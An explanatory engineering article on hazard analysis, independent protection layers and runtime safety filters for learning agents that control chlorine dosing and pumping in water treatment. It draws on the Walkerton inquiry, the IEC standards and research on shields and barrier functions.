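Before an agent or an operator varies a dose within a safe range, someone has to set that range and decide what happens when the water leaves it. Engineers start from the harm and work back to the control actions that could cause it. The result should be a list of testable requirements that apply whether an agent, a PID loop or a person picked the dose.

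### From catchment to critical limit

Drinking-water suppliers already have a method for the first part of this work, the water safety plan. In it, a supplier assesses what could make its water unsafe and sets out how it will prevent that. WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) explains the process step by step. *Water safety plans*, from the UK's Drinking Water Inspectorate, quotes WHO's principle that the assessment must cover every step from catchment to consumer. WHO's guideline chapter *Water Safety Plans* (2022) names two older approaches behind the method: the use of multiple barriers, so that no single treatment step has to be perfect, and hazard analysis and critical control points, which comes from the food industry.

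A critical control point is a step where a loss of control would let a hazard through. Each one needs a measurable limit, a way to monitor it, and an action to take when the process crosses it. For disinfection, the limit might be a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes of contact. A chlorine analyser would monitor the residual, and the plant would stop the supply if it falls below the limit.

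This analysis identifies disinfection as a critical step. An engineer has to look at the control actions themselves to find out how an automatic controller could make disinfection fail.

### Four ways a dose can be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for identifying when each control action would be dangerous, even if all the equipment works as designed. The table shows a simplified analysis of one loop, in which an agent sets the chlorine dose every 15 minutes and a PLC runs the dosing pump.

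| Unsafe action | What happens | Possible causes | What the engineer should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | Microbes survive and reach customers | A reward that favours saving chemical; an analyser that reads high; an empty chlorine tank | A trip on low residual, using a separate analyser |
| Too much | Customers receive heavily chlorinated water | An analyser that reads low; a mistyped setpoint; a confusion of units | A maximum dose in the PLC |
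| Too late | The dose rises after the dirty water has passed | A long interval between decisions; heavy smoothing of a signal | An immediate PLC response to a jump in flow or turbidity |
| Held too long | A dose that suited clear water continues through a storm | A frozen reading; a crashed agent; a lost connection | An expiry time on every setpoint |

A chlorine dose that is safe in the morning can be dangerous in the afternoon. Suppose the agent doses 1.5 mg/L and material in the water uses up 0.8 mg/L, leaving a residual of 0.7 mg/L. If a storm then raises this chlorine demand to 2 mg/L, the same dose leaves no residual. A minimum dose therefore can't guarantee disinfection, so the engineer also has to set a minimum for the measured residual.

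### Walkerton, May 2000

In May 2000, bacteria, mainly a toxic strain of *E. coli*, entered the water supply of Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traced most or all of the contamination to manure spread near a shallow well, Well 5. The farmer had followed proper practice, but 134 mm of rain fell in five days and helped carry the bacteria into the well.

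Ontario's guidelines called for enough chlorine to leave a residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes, but the operators routinely used less. O'Connor concluded that a residual at that level would have killed well over 99% of such bacteria and, for practical purposes, prevented the outbreak. But he also found that the contamination was very likely heavy enough to overwhelm even the dose that normally left 0.5 mg/L. A controller that held this everyday dose perfectly would probably have failed too, as in the storm illustration.

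Staff visited Well 5 on 13, 14 and 15 May but did not measure the chlorine residual. A measurement would almost certainly have shown none. For more than 20 years, they had skipped the measurement on most days and written invented figures in the daily sheets. O'Connor judged that daily measurements would very probably have made the outbreak much smaller and that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented it. The second finding assumes that the monitors had an alarm and, very probably, an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well around the clock and the town had two others. *Part One Recommendations*, Ontario's record of its response to the inquiry, includes O'Connor's call for continuous monitors on groundwater sources that surface water can reach.

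Walkerton had several protections, including chlorination, daily residual checks, written records and laboratory tests, but they all depended on the same few people. The laboratory sent its alarming results to the utility on 17 May. The general manager withheld them from the health unit, which did not issue a boil-water notice until 21 May. O'Connor estimated that disclosure on 19 May would have spared 300 to 400 people from illness.

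A learning controller can create the same dependence by accident if the plant's only chlorine analyser both guides the dose and supplies the log the utility uses to judge the controller. Invented records are also a danger in training, because a model trained on Walkerton's sheets could learn that low doses were adequate if the made-up chlorine residuals looked normal.

Shutting off a contaminated well is safe only if its replacement is safe. When staff turned Well 5 off on 15 May, the town's only remaining supply was Well 7, which pumped unchlorinated water from that morning until 19 May because nobody had installed its new chlorinator. O'Connor found that Well 7 didn't cause the contamination, but an automatic switch to it would have replaced one undisinfected supply with another. A simple interlock that stops a well pump whenever its chlorinator isn't running would have prevented this.

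### Layers of protection

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission cover this kind of automatic protection. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. Under IEC 61508, an engineer first tries to make the design itself safer, then adds protective devices, and relies on warnings to users last. A safer design might, for example, use a dosing pump that physically can't deliver a dangerous dose, even at the plant's lowest water flow. This protection doesn't depend on software.

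Protective devices include safety instrumented functions. In the chlorine loop, such a function could consist of a second analyser, a separate logic unit and a valve that closes the outlet. Its safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the probability that it would fail when needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
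|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) states that single SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry and that engineers should avoid them where practicable, for example by changing the process.

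Layer of protection analysis multiplies these probabilities. As an illustration, suppose the chlorine controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. If that happens, a trip should close the outlet valve, and it fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of harmful events is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

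or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose the alarm reads the same analyser as the controller, and the controller failed because that analyser reads too high. The alarm stays silent, so it earns no credit:

$$0.1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year}$$

The shared analyser makes harm ten times more likely. If the utility accepts at most 0.0001 harmful events a year, the trip now has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, which moves it from the top of SIL 1 to the top of SIL 2. A second analyser for the alarm may well be cheaper than upgrading the trip. If the trip also used the faulty analyser, nothing would be left to stop the event, and the expected frequency of harm would be 0.1 a year.

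Partial dependence between layers also raises the risk considerably. Suppose the alarm and the trip have separate analysers, but 1% of the time a single mistake disables both, such as a technician calibrating them with a bad solution. The chance that both layers fail rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, making harmful events about 11 times as frequent. IEC therefore requires engineers to assess the independence, diversity and physical separation of the layers. It also forbids using a safety function's sensor for ordinary control if the sensor's failure would both disrupt that control and create a need for the trip, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

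The trip's own figure depends on maintenance. If hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and someone tests the trip at intervals of $T$, its average chance of failure on demand is roughly

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested every year will fail about 1 time in 100 when needed. A chlorine analyser that drifts out of range once every two years would need a test every two weeks to be as reliable. These rates are invented, but the analyser is likely to be the weakest part of the trip at many plants.

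### What a utility may claim for its controller

The 0.1 failures a year in the illustration is close to the lowest rate that IEC 61511 allows an engineer to assume for an ordinary controller. Unless the controller itself meets the standard, the assumed rate can't be below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 0.088 failures, or one in about 11 years, and companies usually round the yearly figure to 0.1.

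Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the committee for the US version of the standard, considers this pessimistic for hardware. It implies about ten dangerous failures a year at a plant with 100 loops, which the staff would notice. He defends the rule because people often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, and because $10^{-5}$ an hour is also the boundary of SIL 1 for a controller that works continuously. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate is therefore claiming to have a safety-rated controller, and has to build and maintain it as one.

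The rule also limits how much protection the control system can offer against other failures. The 2003 edition requires an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to have a risk reduction factor below 10, and Kenexis gives the ceiling in the 2016 edition as 10. An alarm that runs in the control system and fails 1 time in 10 is therefore at the limit. The 2016 edition also allows the control system to appear no more than twice in one accident sequence. If its failure starts the event, it can count as at most one protection layer, so a plant can't claim a factor of 10 each for an alarm and a software interlock in the same system.

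Even 0.1 dangerous failures a year may be far too optimistic for a learning agent. Marszal's argument is about hardware that wears out or breaks, but an agent can fail with every part intact because the river has entered a condition that its training data didn't cover. An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so that rate means one dangerous decision in about 350,000. No training results for water controllers come close to supporting that figure.

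If the agent made one dangerous decision a month, the same alarm and trip would allow 0.012 harmful events a year, or about one in 83 years, which is 120 times the original rate. The trip's rating would also need to be reviewed, because IEC 61508 reserves the failure-on-demand scale for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, and rates those needed more often by their dangerous failures per hour. An engineer should therefore count how often the agent triggers the alarm and the trip, and treat a rising count as a fault in the agent even when no harm results.

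### Proving the policy or containing it

Engineers disagree about what kind of guarantee a learned controller needs. Some want a mathematical proof that the policy itself will never choose certain actions. Others assume the policy could do anything its connections allow, and rely on independent safety layers around it.

A simple proof works by tracking ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tiny policy has one neuron. Its inputs are the residual reading $r$ and the flow $q$, scaled to lie between 0.5 and 1:

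$$h = \max(0,\ 1 - 2r + 0.5q), \qquad \text{change in dose} = 0.4h - 0.05$$

The engineer wants to know whether the policy always raises the dose when the residual reads between 0 and 0.5 mg/L. Over those readings and all permitted flows, $h$ lies between 0.25 and 1.5, so the change in dose lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The policy therefore raises the dose for every combination of these inputs, which testing could not establish. For a real network, software repeats the arithmetic layer by layer. The calculated ranges grow wider at each layer, so the software may fail to prove a property that is true.

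ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), describes similar proofs for classifiers and notes that extending them to large networks remains difficult. Size is less of a problem in water treatment, where a policy may have a dozen inputs and a small network. The harder problem is that the proof covers only the analyser's reading of the water. If the analyser reads 0.7 mg/L when the true residual is 0.2 mg/L, the policy may cut the dose without contradicting the proof. Proving that the water itself stays safe would require an accurate model of the plant, which many plants don't have. Retraining also changes the network, so the proof has to be repeated each time.

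Independent protection layers don't depend on how the policy works, and they remain valid after retraining as long as the agent doesn't trigger them more often than the engineer assumed. But they can act only on what a sensor measures in time. A trip on low chlorine won't stop a policy that, over weeks, fouls a membrane or depletes the nitrifying bacteria. Tight limits can also remove the reason for having an agent. TR 5469 warns that a learned component under simple limits may just imitate the limiter.

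The report favours an architecture that tolerates failure over efforts to improve the AI alone. It describes a conventional back-up controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, and a supervisory function that keeps actions inside a safe envelope. A safety filter, which checks each action while the controller runs, is one such supervisory function.

For unsafe drinking water, the case for independent layers is much stronger, because Walkerton-style contamination develops within hours and a chlorine analyser can detect its effect. Proofs are still worth having for a small policy, since they can rule out some bad actions and so reduce how often the trip is needed, but they don't justify removing it. For slow damage, neither approach is enough, and the utility also needs regular laboratory tests and people who review many months of results at once.

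### Where the AI standards stand

TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level, which is how close the AI is to a safety function, and by technology class, which is how well existing safety methods can deal with it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | It operates inside a safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without them, for example for diagnostics (A2) |
| B1, B2 | Engineers use it only while developing a safety-related system |
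| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

Class I technology can meet existing standards. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate set of methods was known for Class III when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

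An agent that chooses a chlorine dose fits best at level C. The report's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a dosing agent does this by running closer to or further from the trip limit. At levels A to C, the report assumes that all learning ends before the system goes into use. Only level D allows for learning during operation.

Janjua and colleagues found that a predictor that kept learning followed the plant better than a frozen one, so a utility may want its controller to keep learning too. But to argue for level D, an engineer would have to show that nothing the agent learns can weaken the trip or trigger it more often than its design allows. The engineer could design the trip for the worst dose the agent can reach, assume the agent chooses that dose often, and keep the agent's software entirely separate from the trip. It is uncertain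 whether an assessor would accept this.

TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they would with IEC 61511. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1, the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024, and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system, AI as a design tool and, in general terms, how security threats affect safety. Until ISO and IEC publish the requirements, an engineer can apply IEC 61511 to the conventional layers and treat the agent as an ordinary controller with no safety credit.

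### When someone causes the failure on purpose

A setpoint of zero chlorine has the same effect on the water whether an attacker or a bad policy chose it, and a falsified residual reading has the same effect as a drifting analyser. The engineer can therefore add attacks as causes in the table of unsafe actions without adding new hazards. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment as part of the hazard work.

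However, multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.01 assumes that the layers fail independently. Someone who gains access to the control network may try to defeat the alarm and the trip together, which would make the product invalid. A trip that the network can't alter would still provide the protection assumed for it, so the engineer should require that no remote command can change its limit or switch it off.

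An event at Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021 shows why the requirement shouldn't depend on who gave the command. Good Morning America reported that, according to investigators, an intruder had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants use in small doses, from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An employee restored the setting within minutes. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recounts how the story became a standard warning about attacks on water systems.

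Two years later, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" in Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). He said it was probably an error by the employee whom others had praised for catching it. The FBI told WTSP, a local television station, only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident, and the sheriff's office said its investigation was still open. The cause remains unsettled, so it would be wrong to cite Oldsmar as a proven attack.

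The dispute matters very little for controller design. The new setting was 111 times the old one. A PLC with a fixed maximum of, say, 200 parts per million would reject a setting of 11,100 whether it came from an intruder, a tired employee or a learning agent. The limit has to be set in the PLC or by the size of the pump, because a limit in the agent's software would not stop a command that bypasses the agent.

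CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on AI in industrial control. The US cybersecurity agency wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the UK. CISA asks operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. CISA also advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, add the AI's failure states to their safety procedures, and log the AI's decisions under its own identity.

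Some of this is hard to combine with a supervisory agent. An agent that acts every 15 minutes would need 96 approvals a day, and an operator who clicks "accept" that often will soon stop reading. A workable compromise is for the operator to approve a narrow range each shift and decide individually on anything outside it. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which would weaken the operator's response to an alarm. Regular shifts without the agent would help preserve that skill.

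CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no standing access back in. This suits an agent that only gives advice. An agent that changes setpoints needs some way to send them into the control network, so a utility that hosts one in the cloud gives up part of this protection. Running the trained policy on a computer inside the plant avoids the problem.

### Requirements that someone can test

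Nobody can test a requirement such as "the agent shall dose safely". IEC asks for more detail in a safety specification, including the trip points, response time, safe state, test interval, and rules for resetting and bypassing the function.

The response time often determines where the sensor has to go. Suppose the contact tank holds water for 45 minutes and the trip's analyser samples it after 15. The analyser updates every 5 minutes, the trip requires two low readings, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. In the worst case, the valve shuts 12 minutes after the bad water reaches the analyser, when that water is still 18 minutes from the outlet. If the analyser were at the outlet, customers would receive bad water for up to 12 minutes before the valve closed.

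The IEC also asks for a check on whether individually safe states become dangerous in combination. Stopping the chlorine pump ends an overdose, but if water keeps flowing, it leaves the plant without disinfection. The safe state for this loop must therefore cover the flow of water as well as the pump. Closing the outlet is also dangerous if the town has no stored water, because low pressure can draw dirty water into the pipes.

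For the chlorine loop, the list might look like this, with numbers that are again only illustrations:

1. **Limits.** The PLC keeps the dose between 1 and 4 mg/L, whatever the source of the command. *Test:* send 0 and 400 from the agent, the operator's screen and the remote connection, and measure what the pump delivers.
2. **Rate of change.** The dose falls by no more than 0.2 mg/L in 15 minutes but may rise to its maximum at once, because a slow rise could leave a storm undertreated. *Test:* request a large step in each direction and time the response.
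3. **Lost data.** If the agent sends no valid setpoint for 20 minutes, or its residual reading is missing or frozen for that long, the PLC switches to a dose formula that the operators have approved. It doesn't hold the last dose. *Test:* disconnect the agent, then separately freeze the reading.
4. **Operator override.** A physical switch removes the agent from control within one second, and only a person at the plant can restore it. *Test:* use the switch while the agent's computer is frozen.
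5. **Safe state.** When a separate analyser reads below 0.5 mg/L twice in a row, an independent trip closes the outlet valve within 12 minutes of the low-chlorine water reaching it. The valve stays closed until someone resets it, and any replacement supply must show an adequate residual before it opens. *Test:* feed chlorine-free water to the analyser with the agent running, and time the valve.

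## Enforcing limits while the controller runs

Some part of the control system has to enforce the requirements at every step, whatever the agent proposes. Training against a constraint, for example with the Lagrangian method, makes breaches rarer but can't stop an individual breach. The mechanisms that can stop one range from a one-line limit in a PLC to an optimisation that plans hours ahead. The more elaborate ones leave the agent more freedom, but their guarantees depend on more assumptions about the plant. The independent trip is still needed with any of them.

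### Bounds, data checks and watchdogs

The simplest device replaces any dose outside a fixed range with the nearest dose inside it:

$$u = \min(\max(u_{agent},\ u_{min}),\ u_{max})$$

A rate limit does the same for the change since the last step. The illustrative limits for the chlorine loop are a range of 1 to 4 mg/L and a fall of at most 0.2 mg/L per step. If the current dose is 2 mg/L and the agent outputs 0.5 mg/L, the PLC applies 1.8 mg/L. These limits need no model of the process, and they guarantee that the command stays in range as long as no later program can overwrite it and the pump delivers the commanded dose. They don't guarantee that the water is properly treated, because the right range changes with the flow and the chlorine demand.

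Data-quality checks protect the agent from bad sensor readings. Software can check that each reading is within a plausible range, has not changed too quickly, agrees with a second sensor and has not frozen. The check for frozen values has to allow for slow instruments, such as the five-minute analysers at Drayton Valley, or it will raise constant false alarms. Discarding suspicious readings is also risky, since Liu's turbidity filter would have kept rejecting a real jump indefinitely. After a few rejections in a row, the program should hand control to the fallback. Only the comparison with a second sensor can catch slow drift.

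A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives from the agent. If the timer runs out, the PLC stops using the agent's setpoint. The message should include a counter that the agent's program advances only after it finishes a new decision. Otherwise, a communication program could keep sending the last setpoint long after the agent had crashed. A watchdog in separate hardware limits how long a stale setpoint can last, but a dangerous setpoint that arrives on time still restarts the timer.

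### A fallback controller and a smooth handover

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. Simplex pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers already trust, and a small decision program chooses between them. The complex controller runs as long as the plant stays in states that the simple one can recover from. Only the simple controller and the decision program need a rigorous safety argument, so engineers can change the complex controller without repeating that work.

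The system has to switch to the fallback controller early enough to keep the plant within its limits. Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres and its level can rise by at most 1.2 metres an hour. The decision program runs every 15 minutes, during which the level could rise by 0.3 metres. The pumps then take 10 minutes to slow down, which could add another 0.2 metres. The fallback must therefore take over at 4.5 metres. Switching at 4.9 metres would be too late, even with a perfect fallback controller.

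Some designs run a trusted, safe policy by default and switch to the learned policy only when that is safe. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Maderbacher and colleagues that takes this approach. It suits a utility that introduces an agent gradually.

The handover itself can disturb the plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is dosing 2.4 mg/L when it stops. The fallback is a PI controller with a gain of 0.5, and the residual is 0.2 mg/L below its setpoint, so the proportional term contributes 0.1. If the integral term still contains 1.2 from the controller's last use, the dose drops to 1.3 at the moment of transfer. To prevent the jump, the program sets the integral term to

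$$I = u_{last} - K_p e = 2.4 - 0.1 = 2.3$$

The PI controller then starts from 2.4 mg/L and adjusts the dose gradually. This method, called bumpless transfer, is the wrong choice when the agent's last dose caused the switch. If the agent had cut the dose to 1 mg/L during a storm, the fallback should jump straight to its own safe dose.

### Shields computed from a model

A shield is a precomputed set of rules that lists the safe actions in each situation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

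The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve could let in 6 litres before it may close again, bringing the tank to 99 if nobody drew any water. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may reopen. An ordinary interlock that closed the valve at 99 litres would either break the three-second rule or let the tank overflow.

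The method treats control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the plant responds in the worst way the model allows. The algorithm starts with every state that meets the limits. It deletes each state in which every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. An action is safe if every possible response to it keeps the plant inside the remaining set. The tank and its valve rule produce a game with 602 states.

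The guarantee always holds for a tank that behaves as the model allows. But if the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their mathematics by counting any departure from the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

Tanks with continuous levels and flows have infinitely many states. Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible states into small cells and simulate every action from several starting points in each cell. They then solve the game on the cells. Sampling can miss a dangerous path, so the resulting shield has no absolute guarantee of safety. For a simulated bouncing ball, their method took 19 minutes, while a method that covers every path took 41 hours and produced a shield that is safe by construction.

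In one of their industrial cases, which resembles a water tank, a pump has to keep the oil in a vessel between a minimum and a maximum while a machine draws from it in a 20-second pattern. The most detailed shield used 1.1 million cells and took over five hours to compute. Brorholt and colleagues then let an agent choose actions at random under the shield for a million simulated runs and found no violation. They conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. If each run lasted 120 seconds, the period they used to measure cost, a year would contain about 263,000 runs, so this result doesn't rule out one violation a year.

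A shield with a million cells may also be too large for a PLC. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes compact shields automatically.

### A barrier on a tank level

When an action is a number instead of a choice from a short list, the enforcing software can look for the smallest correction. This is the usual form of a safety filter:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\ (u - u_{agent})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in U_{safe}$$

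If the agent's proposed action is in the safe set $U_{safe}$, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the action in $U_{safe}$ closest to the proposed one.

A control barrier function is one way to define the safe set. The engineer writes the safety margin as a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state $x$, which is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

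$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < a \le 1$$

The margin may shrink by at most a fraction $a$ per step, so if it starts positive, it can approach zero but can't become negative.

Suppose the 5-metre tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and the level is 4 metres, so the margin is 1 metre. With $a = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least 0.8 metres, which allows the level to rise by 0.2 metres, or 20 cubic metres. Customers will draw at least 30 cubic metres in the next 15 minutes, so the pump may deliver up to 50. The agent proposes 60. This would leave a margin of 0.7 metres if demand is at its lowest, so the filter reduces the amount to 50. If the level does rise to 4.2 metres, the next limit is 46. The filter slows the pump progressively instead of stopping it at the last moment. A smaller $a$ starts the slowing earlier and uses less of the tank's capacity.

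The guarantee requires an accurate level reading, a correct lower limit on demand, and, in every safe state, at least one action that satisfies the condition. In this example, stopping the pump always satisfies it. A tank also needs a lower barrier to prevent it from emptying, and the pump must be able to satisfy both barriers at once.

### Filters that plan ahead

The tank filter works because the pump changes the level within one step. Where an action takes longer to have an effect, the filter has to look further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter for this purpose. In outline, it solves

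$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{agent}\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad x_k \in X, \quad u_k \in U, \quad x_N \in X_f$$

Here $f$ is the process model, $X$ and $U$ are the limits on the plant and on the actions, and $X_f$ is a set of states within which a known controller can safely keep the plant from then on. The filter searches for an $N$-step plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's, then applies only that first action.

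The guarantee holds because every successful search produces a complete safe plan. If the next search fails, the filter can follow the rest of that plan and then hand over to the known controller. The plant must start in a state from which a safe plan exists, and either the model must be accurate or the limits must be tight enough to absorb its errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a model learned from data and account for uncertainty that varies with the state and the action.

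The calculation resembles MPC, but MPC chooses the cheapest plan, whereas the filter only needs to find a safe one and leaves the agent to reduce costs. A utility that already runs MPC could reuse much of its model for the filter. But if that model is good enough to guarantee safety over several hours, the utility should also ask what the agent adds.

Newer work tries to avoid the model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the filter as a small optimisation problem but learn its coefficients through reinforcement learning. They can formally certify that the learned filter keeps the system safe. In numerical tests, their filter intervened less, computed faster and had better safety guarantees than conventional predictive filters. A certificate still needs a stated range of plant behaviour that it covers, and for a treatment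 plant that range would be hard to establish without something close to a model.

### Chlorine when the flow doubles

Disinfection shows why a fixed bound can fail and why a filter may need to predict. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the required product of chlorine residual and contact time is 60 mg-min/L. Water moves through a tank at different speeds, so engineers use an effective contact time, which is the time the fastest tenth of the water takes to reach the outlet. At 100 cubic metres an hour, this is 40 minutes. The outlet residual must then be at least 60/40 = 1.5 mg/L, or 1.6 mg/L if we allow 0.1 for sensor error.

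A second pump starts, the flow doubles, and the effective contact time halves to 20 minutes. The plant now needs 3.0 mg/L before the allowance. A fixed minimum of 1.6 mg/L would accept water that might have had only half the required disinfection. A fixed minimum of 3.1 would be safe at both flows, but at the lower one the water would contain almost twice as much chlorine as it needs. A better minimum depends on the flow $Q$:

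$$C_{min} = \frac{60}{T(Q)} + 0.1, \qquad T(Q) = 40 \times \frac{100}{Q}$$

Delay is still a problem. At 100 cubic metres an hour, about 67 cubic metres enter the tank before a tenth of a dose change reaches the outlet. If some of the fastest-moving water is halfway through the tank when the second pump starts, it has had 20 minutes of contact and will get only 10 more. It then needs a residual of 60/30 = 2.0 mg/L but may have only 1.5 mg/L, and no dose the agent chooses now can reach that water.

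A filter that controls only the dose therefore can't prevent the breach, but one that also controls when the second pump starts can. It first raises the dose until water entering the tank has a residual of 3.1 mg/L, then keeps the flow at 100 cubic metres an hour for 40 minutes. By then, any weaker water still in the tank has had 40 minutes at 1.5 mg/L or more. The stronger water will get at least 20 minutes at 3.0 mg/L, so the second pump can start.

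The filter may also have to limit the flow. If a storm raises the chlorine demand to 2 mg/L and the PLC caps the dose at 4 mg/L, the residual can't exceed 2.0 mg/L. Subtracting the sensor allowance leaves 1.9 mg/L, which requires 31.6 minutes of contact and a flow of no more than about 127 cubic metres an hour. These calculations assume that the residual stays constant along the tank. In a real tank it decays, so the filter would also need a model of the decay.

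### Stormwater ponds at Aalborg

Researchers at Aalborg have applied formal methods to stormwater ponds, which collect rain from streets and release it slowly into a stream. A fuller pond gives dirt more time to settle but leaves less room for the next storm. The researchers use UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that can compute every safe choice from a formal model and then use reinforcement learning to find the best strategy that makes only those choices.

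Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, simulated a pond near Aarhus over three days with five spells of rain. The controller chose among three valve settings once an hour. The pond overflowed if the water reached 300 cm. When the level started at 100 cm, the pond overflowed for 1.8 minutes on average with the existing fixed outlet. The computed strategy lowered the water before the rain to prevent overflow, but its penalty for poor settling was 22% higher than the fixed outlet's. When the level started at 0 cm, leaving more room for rain, the penalty was 18% lower.

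The strategy met the safety specification that Goorden and colleagues had set, but that specification left out the pond's permitted discharge, which they give as 95 litres a second. The strategy's largest valve setting was 1.5 times that, or about 143 litres a second.

In *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2024) capped the largest setting at the permitted discharge. Their safety claim was more modest, because the tool can compute a guaranteed safe strategy only if it can convert the model into a certain kind of game, which is difficult for a pond described by differential equations. They instead added a penalty of 10,000 for each minute of overflow, more than the settling cost of three days with the pond at its lowest level. Unlike a shield, this penalty discourages overflow but does not block the actions that lead to it. When the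 pond started at 100 cm, the probability of overflow was between 0 and 5%, compared with 10 to 19% for the fixed outlet, and the settling cost rose by 7%.

The 2024 study also recalculated the strategy as new readings arrived. It tested the strategy on a separate, more detailed simulator of the pond, which is more realistic than testing on the model that produced the strategy. In one heavy-rain scenario, the strategy cut overflow time by 95% and improved settling by 29% compared with the fixed outlet. Both studies were done only in simulation.

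### Rooftop tanks with a robust fallback

A different kind of guarantee compares the agent with its fallback. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pumps that fill rooftop tanks, which also supply water for fighting fires. A neural network schedules the pumping to reduce energy use and carbon emissions. The fallback is a simple algorithm that keeps each 80-cubic-metre tank near half full without using forecasts.

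Yang and colleagues define risk as a weighted sum of the squared deviation from half full and the squared energy use, added up over the day. At every hour, the total must satisfy

$$R_h \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\dagger}$$

where $R_h$ is the risk so far, $R_h^{\dagger}$ is what the fallback would have accumulated on its own, and $\lambda$ is the extra risk that the utility accepts. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the controller may accumulate 40% more risk than the fallback.

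Two obvious designs don't work. One mixes the two controllers' actions in fixed proportions, but bad enough advice from the network can outweigh the fallback's action in any such mixture. The other checks the inequality one hour at a time, which can leave the controller in a state where no action satisfies it. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring energy use, that the fallback would have accumulated a risk of 100 and the real controller has used its full allowance of 140. The real tank is 6 cubic metres from its target, but under the fallback it would be on target. The next hour adds 36 to the real total and nothing to the fallback's, so no pumping decision can satisfy the inequality.

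To avoid the trap, Yang and colleagues hold part of the allowance in reserve:

$$R_h + \phi_h \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{\dagger}$$

The reserve $\phi_h$ grows with the squared gap between the real tank's level and the level it would have had under the fallback. With this reserve, the action that the fallback would have taken is provably always allowed, so the controller always has at least one allowed action. If the network's action is not allowed, the controller applies the nearest allowed action, as a safety filter does.

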